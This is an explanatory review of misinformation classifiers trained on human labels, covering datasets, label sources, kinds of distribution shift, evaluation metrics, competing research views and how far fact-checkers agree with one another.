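# How well misinformation classifiers trained on human labels hold up when the data change

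## Misinformation classifiers, their labels and distribution shift

A misinformation classifier is a computer model that predicts whether a claim, social-media post or news article is false or unreliable. Its makers train it on examples that people have already labeled, rather than writing rules for telling true from false. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those labels as closely as it can.

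Misinformation classifiers are appealing because they can score millions of items at little cost per item. Professional fact-checkers are few and need time for each verdict, and *A Survey on the Role of Crowds in Combating Online Misinformation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports that fact-checks tend to cover only a small number of viral claims. According to the same survey, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube all run such classifiers.

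Misinformation classifiers are trained on old news and then used to classify new news. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) observe in *Yesterday's News* that people value news mainly for its novelty, so a classifier in use keeps encountering names, events and connections that were absent from its training examples. Researchers call any such difference between a model's training data and the data it later processes a distribution shift. They disagree about how much it harms the classifiers' performance, partly because studies use the same words for different things, so an article that counts as "fake" in one dataset can count as "real" in another.

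### How the classifiers work

Most studies treat the task as binary classification. The model gives each item x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, roughly an estimated probability that the item is false, and a threshold (usually 0.5) converts the score into a label. The input is often text alone, but some datasets include more. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a dataset of political statements that also records the speaker, party, job, home state and "credit history", a count of the speaker's earlier inaccurate statements. This count also includes the statement being classified, so the model receives part of the answer unless researchers subtract that statement.

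To build and test a classifier, researchers divide a dataset into parts. *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* (Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve approaches on ten datasets. It split any dataset that had no predefined parts into 60 per cent for training, 20 per cent for validation (choosing settings) and 20 per cent for the final test. An in-domain test uses held-out items from the same dataset, while a cross-dataset test trains on one dataset and tests on another. A leave-one-dataset-out test trains the model on every available dataset except one and tests it on that one, which is closer to the situation of a platform that has a large archive and encounters a new topic.

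The oldest family of models counts words. It represents each article as a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, and ignores word order. The numbers are usually TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) weights. A word's weight in a document is the number of times it occurs there multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. "The" has a weight of zero because it occurs in every document, while "hoax" has a high weight because it occurs in few. Logistic regression then learns one coefficient per word, multiplies each word's weight in the article by its coefficient, adds up the products to get z, and converts z into a score s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Support vector machines and naive Bayes, which are also common, use the same counts but separate the classes by different criteria. An analyst can list the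 coefficients and see which words push an article towards "false", but the model has no coefficient for a word that first appears after training.

A fine-tuned encoder starts from a neural network, such as BERT or its later relative DeBERTa, that has already been trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT learned largely by predicting blanked-out words. Such a network represents each word by a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so "shot" has different numbers in a vaccination story and a crime report. Fine-tuning adds a small classification layer on top and continues the training on labelled news. Researchers may train the whole network or only part of it. Verhoeven and colleagues froze most of DeBERTa's weights and trained the final layers and, very slowly, the table that converts word fragments into numbers. Dell'Oglio and colleagues chose the version of BERT that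 keeps capital letters, because capitalisation can be a sign of fake news. Older convolutional and recurrent neural networks fall between the word-counters and the encoders, because they start from ready-made word vectors but learn everything else from the labelled news.

A prompted language model can classify news without being trained on labelled news items. The researcher gives the model an item with an instruction asking whether it is real or fake, and takes the verdict from the text the model generates. The prompt contains no labelled examples in the zero-shot setting and a handful in the few-shot setting, and the model's parameters do not change in either. Dell'Oglio and colleagues ran three openly available models this way (Llama3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Zephyr-7B). They tried three wordings of the prompt on the validation data and set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output,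 to zero to get deterministic answers. Researchers still need labels to choose the wording and score the answers. It is also hard to rule out that the model's original training text included the test items or articles debunking them.

### Where the labels come from

Verhoeven and colleagues sort datasets by whether each verdict applies to a claim, an article or a publisher. In LIAR, which Wang drew from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, each verdict applies to a claim. One entry is Donald Trump's remark that gross domestic product had fallen below zero and that this never happens. PolitiFact counted 42 times in 68 years that GDP growth had been below zero and rated the remark "Pants on Fire", its lowest grade. In article-level datasets, a whole article receives a single verdict, although it can contain twenty accurate sentences and one lie. In publisher-level datasets, the makers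 label every article with its outlet's reliability rating.

Labels take less work to collect at each broader level, because there are fewer things to judge, but they also get noisier. Reliable outlets run sensational or subjective pieces to draw readers, and unreliable ones may mix in accurate reports to look trustworthy. Users of publisher-level labels therefore rely on a weaker assumption, stated by Verhoeven and colleagues, that an article from a reliable publisher is more likely to be factual than one from an unreliable publisher. This can hold on average over four million articles and still fail for an individual article.

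Many datasets mix labels for individual stories with labels for whole publishers. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) has a political collection and a celebrity collection. For the political one, the team took PolitiFact's verdicts and fetched the articles they referred to. If the original page was gone, they looked for an archived copy or used the closest match from a Google search. The celebrity collection uses GossipCop, a site that scored entertainment stories from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). GossipCop's headlines corrected the stories it checked, such as one saying that Jennifer Aniston was "NOT" wearing Brad Pitt's engagement ring "Despite Report", so the team removed the negative words and searched for the original story. Nearly 90 per cent of GossipCop's stories scored below 5, because the site existed to expose false ones. To get enough true stories, the team added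 articles from the entertainment site E! Online and labelled them all real on the basis of their publisher.

ISOT is a collection of some 44,000 articles. The University of Victoria, where the dataset originated, says they come from legitimate news sites and from sites that PolitiFact had flagged as unreliable. According to Cultural Cartography's *corpus isot fake news*, a lightly cleaned copy, every real article comes from Reuters. Dell'Oglio and colleagues list ISOT's annotation criterion as manual annotation of fake and real news, but at most the sites were annotated manually, not the individual articles. A model trained on this dataset can therefore learn a shortcut, most obviously Reuters house style, which goes with the label in the training data but does not make an item true or false.

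An expert label is a verdict by a professional fact-checker, journalist or subject specialist that serves as the answer for a training example. PolitiFact's editors supplied the labels in LIAR, using six grades from "pants on fire" to "true" and giving a written justification for each verdict. *Sentimental LIAR* (2020) reports in its review of datasets that the annotators for PHEME, a set of Twitter rumours, were journalists who followed nine news events as they happened.

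The second kind of label comes from crowds and combines the judgements of several lay people. The largest example is CREDBANK, which Mitra and Gilbert (2015) built from a running 1 per cent sample of Twitter. For every million tweets, software proposed 50 topics. Ten paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, read tweets on each topic and decided whether they concerned a real event; six had to agree. Of 46,850 topics, 1,049 passed. Thirty workers then judged how credible each event was within hours of its appearance on Twitter, often before anybody could know how the story would turn out, so the labels record what people believed at the time. The labels also have no natural cut-off. Using 70 per cent agreement among the workers, Mitra and Gilbert put the share of the stream that was not credible at about 23 per cent, but a different cut-off would have given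 a different share.

The third source is user reports. Several collections from the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat include only items that users had flagged. Publisher ratings do not fit neatly into this scheme, because the most widely used ones come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website where lay volunteers assess the bias and credibility of outlets after studying their record. All of these judges, including the professionals, make mistakes.

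Fact-checkers also choose which articles to judge, and Nørregaard, Horne and Adalı (2019), in *NELA-GT-2018*, argue that they concentrate on those that attract a lot of attention, so datasets of fact-checked items may miss whole types of misinformation. To avoid this, Nørregaard and colleagues collected everything that 194 outlets published on their own websites between February and November 2018, 713,534 articles in all, and attached ratings of the outlets. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) kept those outlets, added 66 and reached 1.12 million articles. Gruppi, Horne and Adalı (2021), in *NELA-GT-2020*, gathered nearly 1.8 million articles from 519 sources. *NELA-GT-2022* (2022) has 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets, 337 of which have a rating. Verhoeven and colleagues later merged the yearly corpora and found so many labelling errors that they relabelled every publisher using Media Bias/Fact Check.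 They also removed duplicates and unreadable pages, and the resulting dataset, misinfo-general, has 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers.

| Dataset | Size | Years | Who labelled it | What "false" meant | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR | 12,836 short statements | Mainly 2007–2016 | PolitiFact editors | A low grade out of six; in two-class studies typically "pants on fire", "false" or "barely true" | Wang |
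| FakeNewsNet: PolitiFact | 432 fake and 624 real articles | Released 2018; dates for 463 articles | PolitiFact journalists and specialists | PolitiFact had ruled the story fake | Shu and colleagues |
| FakeNewsNet: GossipCop | 5,323 fake and 16,817 real articles | Released 2018; dates for 12,677 articles | GossipCop for "fake"; publisher alone for "real" | A GossipCop score below 5 out of 10 | Shu and colleagues |
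| ISOT | 22,828 fake and 21,416 real articles | 2016–2017 | The dataset's makers, by website, with PolitiFact and Wikipedia as guides | The article came from an unreliable site | Cultural Cartography |
| PHEME | 330 rumour threads, 4,843 tweets, 9 events | Released 2016 | Journalists | The rumour was false in the journalists' judgement | *Sentimental LIAR* |
| CREDBANK | About 60 million tweets on 1,049 events | 96 days, October 2014 to February 2015 | 30 Mechanical Turk workers per event | Low perceived credibility; no fixed cut-off | Mitra and Gilbert |
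| NELA corpora | 7.2 million articles in six yearly sets | 2017–2022 | Media Bias/Fact Check volunteers, by outlet, from the 2018 set onwards | The outlet had a poor rating; in misinfo-general, "questionable source", "conspiracy-pseudoscience" or "satire" | Verhoeven and colleagues |

Versions of a dataset with the same name can differ in content. The "Politifact" set in Dell'Oglio and colleagues' comparison has 183 fake and 321 real articles, about half the size of the one in FakeNewsNet, and their version of ISOT has 27 more fake articles than the cleaned copy. Datasets also differ in how they define misinformation. Most definitions require an intention to deceive, but Verhoeven and colleagues note that this intention is ambiguous in datasets such as PHEME and GossipCop, which in practice define misinformation as a lack of credible information.

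### Kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an item and y its label, with y = 1 for false. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), and a distribution shift means that the distribution in use differs from the one in training. The joint distribution can be factored as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), and the standard categories of shift are defined by which factor changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out these categories in this notation.

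In covariate shift, the distribution of articles, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an article, P(y|x), stays the same. Suppose a classifier is trained on political news from 2019 and then has to judge articles about COVID-19 in the spring of 2020. The vocabulary and subjects are new, but an article with given content is as true or false as it would have been before. This shift would not harm a model that had learned P(y|x) correctly for every possible article, but real models learn it only for the kinds of articles they were trained on. For other articles they extrapolate, possibly from features that happened to accompany falsehood in the training data.

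In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same, so false stories look the same but make up a larger or smaller share of the total. The share of false posts might jump for a week after a hurricane, for example. More often, the shift comes from how the dataset was built. Roughly half of the articles in ISOT are fake, and hardly any live news feed has a share that high. By Bayes' rule, the corrected odds that an item is false are the original odds multiplied by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. If half of the training articles were false and an article scores 0.9, its odds of being false are 9 to 1. In a feed where one article in twenty is false, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/19, so the article's odds fall to 9/19. The correct score is then about 0.32, which means the article is probably true.

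Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) itself. Yang and colleagues give the example of a language model trained before 2023 that is later asked which team Lionel Messi plays for. As a news claim, "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" was true in 2022 and false a year later, after he moved to Inter Miami. Analyzing style or vocabulary more carefully won't help a text classifier here, because the sentence is the same in both years and doesn't contain the information needed to tell whether it is true.

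Misinformation datasets also differ in what annotators were told to count as false. Satire is the clearest case. LIAR contains a claim from Facebook that newly elected Republican senators had signed a pledge to abolish food stamps. The story came from a website that inconspicuously describes itself as satirical, and PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire". Satirical publishers are also labeled unreliable in misinfo-general. But in FakeVsSatire, one of the ten datasets that Dell'Oglio and colleagues used, satire is the "real" class, and in another, Horne, the real class includes both satire and ordinary reporting. A model trained on one of these datasets and tested on another can therefore be marked wrong for applying the labels it learned.

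The recorded label ỹ can differ from the truth y. The two are related by P(ỹ|x) = Σ P(ỹ|y, x) P(y|x), where the sum runs over the two possible values of y. A change in the world alters P(y|x), while a change in the annotation guidelines alters P(ỹ|y, x). Researchers observe ỹ but not y, so the two changes can look identical in the data, and researchers have to read the guidelines to tell them apart.

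The types of shift are hard to separate in real data. When Dell’Oglio and colleagues move from one dataset to another, the topic, the medium (tweets, short claims, full articles), the source, the period and the labelling rules all change together. Their design measures robustness to these changes combined and, as they acknowledge, cannot separate the causes. Verhoeven and colleagues try to separate them by dividing the misinfo-general dataset along six axes (time, event, topic, publisher, political leaning and type of misinformation) and holding other factors steady where they can. For instance, the split by time tests only on publishers that the model saw in training. All six splits aim to produce covariate shift under a single labelling scheme. The drawback is that this scheme assigns labels only at the publisher level.

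### How researchers score a classifier

Take an invented example of 1,000 articles, 100 of them false. A classifier with its threshold at 0.5 produces this table, known as a confusion matrix:

| | Classifier says "false" | Classifier says "true" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 false articles | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) |
| 900 true articles | 40 (false positives, FP) | 860 (true negatives, TN) |

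Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 940/1,000, or 0.94. This is only slightly better than the 0.90 a classifier would score by calling every article true.

Precision is the share of flagged articles that are false, TP/(TP + FP) = 80/120 = 0.67. Recall is the share of false articles that the classifier flags, TP/(TP + FN) = 80/100 = 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall) = 0.73. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

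F1 ignores the 860 true negatives, so its value depends on which class is called positive. Computed for the true articles, the same table gives an F1 of 0.97. A paper that reports "F1" without naming the class, or that averages over both classes (0.85 here), may therefore be describing a quite different performance from the one the reader imagines. F1 also changes with the class proportions. If the same classifier, still catching 80 per cent of false articles and wrongly flagging 4.4 per cent of true ones, were tested on 500 false and 500 true articles, its precision would rise to 0.95 and its F1 to 0.87.

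For this reason Verhoeven and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) when they compare experiments. It uses all four cells:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MCC is 0 for chance-level prediction, 1 for a perfect classifier and −1 for one that is always wrong. It is 0.70 for the table above and 0.77 on the balanced test set, a change half as large as F1's. The difference between the two metrics is clearest for a useless classifier that flags everything. On balanced data, its F1 is 0.67, which might pass for modest success, but its MCC is 0 by convention.

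All of these measures need a threshold. Two others, ROC-AUC and average precision, depend only on the order in which the scores rank the items. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), as the threshold falls from 1 to 0, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. Equivalently, ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so random scoring gives 0.5. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at each false item in the ranked list, starting from the top. Its chance level is the share of false items in the data, so it falls when false items are rare, while ROC-AUC does not. ROC-AUC can therefore make a classifier look better than it is. If only one article in a hundred is false, the classifier above still catches 80 per cent of the false articles and its ROC-AUC is unchanged, but about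 85 per cent of the articles it flags are true.

A ranking metric can also stay high while the classifier's decisions at a fixed threshold become much less accurate. Suppose four false posts score 0.92, 0.84, 0.70 and 0.56, and six true posts score 0.62, 0.40, 0.30, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.08. The false post scores higher in 23 of the 24 possible pairs of a false post and a true one, so ROC-AUC is 0.96. Average precision is 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags all four false posts and one true one, for an F1 of 0.89.

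Now suppose the topic changes, fewer of the familiar warning signs appear in the text, and every score drops by half. The scores keep their order, so ROC-AUC is still 0.96 and average precision is still 0.95. The highest score, however, is now 0.46, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the classifier flags nothing and recall and F1 are both zero. A threshold of 0.25 would restore the old verdicts exactly, but finding it requires labelled examples from the new topic, and there are hardly any in the first days of a news event. A prompted language model that answers only "real" or "fake" gives no score to apply a new threshold to.

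## Four views on whether the classifiers can be relied on

Most researchers accept that misinformation classifiers do worse on unfamiliar material, but they disagree about the cause and therefore about how to fix it. Detector builders believe that false news looks different from true news, and that better data and training will make the classifiers work on new topics. Evaluation critics think the classifiers' high scores come largely from how researchers assembled the datasets. Label sceptics distrust the human verdicts that the classifiers learn from. A fourth group would replace the trained classifier with a general language model, with or without a search for evidence. Some researchers hold two of these views.

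### The builders' case

People who build these classifiers start from the idea that making a story up leaves traces in its language. *Fake News Early Detection* (2019) takes this from the Undeutsch hypothesis in forensic psychology, which holds that accounts of real experiences differ in content and quality from invented ones. For news, the hypothesis suggests that false stories differ from true ones in word frequency, grammar and psychological attributes such as sentiment. *Predictive linguistic cues for fake news* (2022) calls such traces "language leakage". *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) concludes that some patterns in the style of fake news are "distinguishable from those of the true news". The differences may extend to how an article is structured. *Linguistic-style-aware Neural Networks for Fake News Detection* (2023) represents each article as a tree, with sentence grammar at one level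 and discourse structure at another, and reports that fake articles have smaller and narrower discourse trees.

Horne and Adalı (2017), in *This Just In*, offer a reason to expect the differences. In their three datasets, fake news resembled satire more than real news, with a lot packed into the title and a simple, repetitive body. They therefore reject the common assumption that fake news imitates real news to fool readers. They infer that its writers aim at people who won't read past the title, and that it persuades by linking a name with an accusation rather than by argument. If they are right, the style helps fake stories persuade, so future fake stories should have it too.

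Builders can also use the way a story spreads as a signal. *Network-based Fake News Detection* (2019) classifies stories by patterns in the network of users who share them, and its best version reached 93 per cent accuracy on a PolitiFact dataset. These patterns don't depend on the story's wording, so a new topic does not necessarily affect them. But they take time to accumulate, while a classifier that reads only the text can judge a story before anyone has shared it.

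Builders can also point to a long record of high scores. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) reports that about 70 per cent of the papers that report performance claim more than 80 per cent accuracy on at least one task. Builders accept that classifiers do worse on new topics, but attribute this to training. They argue that a model trained only on articles about one election cannot distinguish signs of falsehood from features specific to that election. If it is trained on many topics, the features specific to any one election stop predicting the label, while the signs of falsehood still predict it.

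Dell'Oglio and colleagues describe two kinds of model that follow from this idea. One kind learns features that are the same in every domain. In a common version, a second network predicts which domain an article came from, using the model's internal numbers, and the model is adjusted until those predictions fail. The other kind, called a mixture of experts, trains several specialised components and weights their outputs differently for each article. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) change the training data instead. They use a language model to paraphrase and summarise the articles and even out their emotional tone, so that an angry tone, for example, no longer goes with the label "false".

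The classifiers' builders acknowledge some limits in their own papers. *A Survey of Fake News* notes that the style of fake news may vary between subjects and languages and change over time. It adds that writers can alter their style once they know what a detector looks for, so detection is at times a "cat-and-mouse game".

### The evaluation critics

The critics argue that judging a claim generally requires evidence from outside the text. "The governor signed the bill on Tuesday" reads the same whether she signed it or not. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) starts from this premise and asks how so many papers can report accuracies above 0.99. Either the task is easier than it sounds, or the accuracy figures measure something other than whether claims are true.

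Suppose a text x has probability p = P(y = 1|x) of being false. A classifier that sees only x must give the same verdict every time it meets x, so on average it cannot be right more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. If 70 per cent of the claims with a certain wording are false, the classifier can average at most 70 per cent accuracy on those claims. An accuracy of 0.99 on a whole dataset therefore means that the label can almost always be predicted from the text in that dataset. This may be because false news is nearly always written in a recognisably different way, or because whoever collected the data put texts that look different into the two classes, for reasons unrelated to truth.

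Critics have found many such reasons. The corpus behind *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* is a copy of ISOT, whose true articles all come from one newswire. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) found that the words most strongly associated with "unreliable" in FakeNewsNet were mainly names of celebrities, such as "Brad", "Pitt" and "Jenner", which they attribute to the fact-checking sites' choice of stories. Verhoeven and colleagues add that the makers of some datasets produced falsehoods by editing true articles, so a model can succeed by telling the editor's style from the original author's. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021) reports that on the Twitter16 benchmark, the first three digits of a tweet's identification number, which carry information about its date, were enough to match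 the best published classifiers.

Publisher-level labels create the same problem on a larger scale. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model can score well by "directly memorizing the site-label mapping instead of modeling the real task". Deleting the outlets' names does not prevent this. Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, removed some 4,100 words and phrases that name news sites, and still suspected that classifiers were relying on habits such as the *New York Times*'s use of "Mr." for the president. Zhou and colleagues add that a platform can block a known bad site with a simple list, so a classifier is useful mainly for sites that nobody has rated yet. The usual random split puts articles from the same sites in both training and test data, so it does not test that case.

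Xiao and Mayer make a more general complaint. They say they know of "no robust invariant" in the meaning of a statement that marks it as misinformation. Classifiers of whole articles therefore detect proxies, such as emotional language or a satirical style, which writers can avoid once they know about them.

The critics do not all draw the same conclusion. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017) reports that style can separate hyperpartisan news and satire from mainstream news but cannot detect fake news on its own. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to datasets that are small, cover a short period or include few publishers. They also see early evidence that a larger and more varied dataset helps, which brings their view close to that of the builders. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors* (2023) cautions that its results do not justify dismissing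 every detector in use, because the robustness of each one must be studied separately.

Builders and critics of the classifiers can agree that text and label are correlated in the existing datasets. They disagree about whether the correlation comes from how people write false news or from how the collectors built the datasets. If it comes from the writing, it should reappear in new data, but there is no reason to expect that if the collectors introduced it.

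### The label sceptics and the defenders of crowds

Even if the datasets were free of shortcuts and every test used new publishers, label sceptics would still object that the classifier learns what people judged to be false rather than what is false. People also err systematically, catching clumsy hoaxes but labelling calm, well-sourced fabrications as true, so the classifier learns to treat such fabrications as true news.

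In an invented example, annotators label 70 of 100 fabricated stories as true. A classifier that calls all 100 true is wrong about every story, but it agrees with 70 of the labels, and training rewards that agreement. If the same annotators labelled the test set, the classifier's score there also looks respectable. Collecting more labels from them only makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answers.

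Parts of this argument appear in papers that don't go as far as its conclusion. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017) discusses a dataset labelled by BS Detector, a browser extension that flags dubious websites, and warns that a model trained on it "is really learning the parameters of BS Detector". It proposes a better dataset, FakeNewsNet, labelled by human experts. A label sceptic would reply that a model trained on FakeNewsNet is really learning the experts' judgements. In *Higher Ground?*, Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020) found that the apparent amount of fake news in coverage of the 2016 American election varied significantly with the list of fake and traditional sites they took as ground truth (from 2 to 40 per cent, in Xiao and Mayer's summary). Where the lists disagree, a classifier that matches one can't also match the others.

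Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, share some of these worries. They note that professional fact-checkers often disagree, and object to treating a single fact-checker's ratings as the truth when training a model. But they conclude that the solution is to use more judges. The average of many independent judgements can be accurate even if each one is poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel. They therefore balance their groups between Democrats and Republicans. They also assign articles to recruited raters instead of letting users choose what to flag, which makes it harder for an organised group to skew the results.

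Allen and colleagues concede that individual raters often misjudged headlines, but they found that the average rating of a small group agreed with fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. They also recommend using such ratings as training data because these "can help artificial intelligence adapt more quickly". The ratings cost about $0.90 per story, according to MIT News, so a platform could afford many of them. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reviews further research in favour of crowds. According to He and colleagues, ordinary users are already present when a false story emerges, and recent studies attribute 96 per cent of the replies countering misinformation to them.

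The weak point in this defence is its assumption that raters' errors are independent. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but if a story fools most raters, their average rating will be wrong too. If the story also fools the fact-checkers, comparing their ratings with the crowd's won't reveal the mistake. However, Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers researched each article while the crowd read only its headline and opening, so a shared first impression can't explain all of the agreement.

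Builders can reply that if Horne and Adalı are right that most fake news isn't written to look real, truly deceptive items are rare and do little damage to the labels. But fact-checkers prefer stories that attract attention, so subtle misinformation may be more common than it is in the datasets. Builders can also argue that a model may detect what readers miss. *Predictive linguistic cues for fake news* cites an experiment in which people recognised only 45 per cent of fake headlines and the best model reached 94 per cent accuracy. But such a comparison is possible only when somebody already knows which headlines are fake, and the sceptics are concerned about labels from people who don't know.

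### Replacing the trained classifier

If the truth of a claim depends on facts outside the text, one remedy is to give the system those facts. A large language model has already absorbed many from its general training. It needs no training on labelled news, so it is less likely to learn a dataset's quirks. Dell'Oglio and colleagues call such models "a promising alternative" that is less accurate than a specialised classifier on the dataset the classifier was trained on, but also less dependent on large amounts of labelled news. Wan and colleagues likewise found that rewriting the texts barely affected prompted models but sharply reduced the accuracy of trained detectors, although the prompted models were much less accurate to begin with.

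Retrieval goes further by searching the web or a curated collection for material about the claim, adding what it finds to the prompt, and asking the model for a verdict based on that evidence. *VeraCT Scan* (2024) works this way and also gives reasons for its verdicts, which a reader can check. Retrieval is most attractive where facts change. For example, a retrieval system can find Lionel Messi's move on a current news page even if the model's training data predate it.

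Dell'Oglio and colleagues caution that retrieval-based systems are very sensitive to the quality and coverage of what they retrieve. In the first hours of a news event, there may be little to find, or only copies of the false story. Label sceptics can also argue that a model's general knowledge comes from people too. If most of the web repeats a falsehood, the model may have learned it as fact, and a search may seem to confirm it. Nor does retrieval always improve results on the old benchmarks. The GPT version of *VeraCT Scan* reached 79 per cent accuracy on the BuzzFeedNews dataset, compared with 88 per cent for the best earlier method.

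### The disputed questions

The four views lead to different predictions on eight questions.

1. How often are the labels right? Close agreement between crowds and fact-checkers, on hard items as well as easy ones, would support the defenders of crowds. Evidence that most annotators pass the same false items would support the sceptics. Agreement can't settle the matter alone, since people who believe the same hoax agree perfectly. The best evidence comes from items whose truth somebody has established by other means.

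2. What does a classifier learn from deceived annotators? Researchers can train one on labels with known mistakes and score it against the truth. The sceptics expect it to repeat the mistakes. It might instead correct them, if the stories that fooled people share features with those that did not, and that would favour the builders. *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads* (2017) uses a less direct design. It trains one classifier on the crowd labels of CREDBANK and another on the journalists' labels of PHEME, then scores both against verdicts by BuzzFeed journalists. A win for the crowd-trained classifier would help the defenders of crowds, though the datasets also cover different events.

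3. Do the classifiers detect falsehood, or recognise publishers and topics? Zhou and colleagues gave each website an arbitrary label and trained models on those. Reliability is no help in this task, so the closer the scores come to those with the real labels, the stronger the critics' case. The builders need classifiers that keep their scores on unseen publishers. They can take some comfort from Bozarth and Budak, whose style-based and spread-based classifiers lost less on new sites than the ones that relied on particular words.

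4. How much performance is lost, and under which changes? A small loss, or one that a new threshold repairs, suits the builders; a fall to near chance suits the critics. The pattern matters as well. A classifier that copes with later articles from familiar publishers and fails on new publishers has probably learned to recognise publishers. Zhou and colleagues saw no clear decline over the year after their training data, whereas two of Bozarth and Budak's text classifiers did worse on later articles.

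5. Can writers evade the classifiers cheaply? The critics are right about proxies if a reworded story with the same meaning gets through. Builders may hope that evasion has a price, because a writer who gives up the sensational title may also give up the readers. That hope fails if a language model can put the story into sober prose without making it less convincing.

6. Can training methods close the gap? Builders would have to show results close to the in-domain level on a dataset that played no part in designing or training the method. If the gains appear only on the topics or disguises that a model has practised on, the critics' diagnosis stands. Steady improvement with larger and more varied data would suit both the builders and Verhoeven and colleagues.

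7. Do language models avoid the problem? Their advocates need similar scores across datasets, including on news that appeared after the model's training ended. High scores on old stories and lower ones on new stories would suggest that the model remembers published verdicts. A retrieval system that succeeds only after fact-checkers have reported is looking up their answers. Failure by a small model would not show that a much larger one must fail.

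8. Do the classifiers work on live platforms? False items may be rare there, so builders must show that a classifier finds a useful share of them without too many false alarms. How many is too many depends on the use. Bozarth and Budak point out that an advertising service which bans sites needs high precision, because a wrongly banned outlet loses income. Somebody compiling a list of suspect sites for manual review can accept many false alarms in return for high recall. The same classifier might therefore be unfit to remove articles and still be worth having as a filter for human reviewers.

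## How far fact-checkers and crowds get the labels right

Researchers usually grade both crowds and classifiers against the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. Those grades would be a poor measure of accuracy if fact-checkers often gave opposite verdicts on the same claim.

### Where fact-checkers agree and disagree

Several people usually contribute to a verdict. At RMIT ABC Fact Check, an Australian unit, a researcher asks specialists about the evidence, the chief fact-checker reviews the statement, and the team then discusses the verdict (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, 2021). Across the 60 statements sampled for that paper, the unit used up to 30 differently worded verdicts, which it also groups as "positive", "in-between" and "negative".

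PolitiFact chooses which claims to check by asking whether a statement rests on a checkable fact, sounds wrong or misleading, is significant, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder whether it is true (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023, *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*). Its staff then decide what the speaker meant and which of six grades fits. Two organisations can make different choices at any of these steps even when they agree on the facts.

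Fact-checkers differ most over which claims they check. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that only one statement in ten had been checked by both. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, found even less overlap between PolitiFact and Snopes, a site that began by debunking internet rumours. Of the 11,639 claims that Snopes checked between 2016 and August 2022, 749 (6.4 per cent) had a match at PolitiFact. The overlap was greater for Donald Trump's presidency, because the *Post* tried to catalogue all his false and misleading statements and listed 30,573. Even so, Markowitz and colleagues could not find in that list 116 of the 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. Choosing different claims is not an error, but it means that most expert labels rest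 on the judgement of a single organisation.

When two organisations do check the same claim, they often disagree about the grade. The *Post* awards one to four "Pinocchios", and Markowitz and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.45 between its grades and PolitiFact's for 109 Trump statements. Both sets of grades left out the truer end of the scale, which tends to lower a correlation. The grades matched almost perfectly for statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire" but looked close to random for those it rated "half true". For example, the *Post* gave four Pinocchios to Trump's remark that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it "half true", noting that he had received a personal award for donating land. Lim also found good agreement on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements rated "half true" or "mostly false".

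This matters for classifiers trained on LIAR, because studies that use two classes typically split PolitiFact's grades between "barely true" (an older name for "mostly false") and "half true". Lim found fact-checkers least consistent at this point on the scale, so a different organisation could easily have put many of the statements near the split into the other class.

Flat contradictions about truth appear to be rare. Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to 521 of Lee and colleagues' 749 matched claims, or 69.6 per cent. The team then read the other 228 pairs to find out why they differed:

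| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "miscaptioned" and "satire" | 98 |
| The two sites concentrated on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes had rated the claim "unproven", PolitiFact "false" | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

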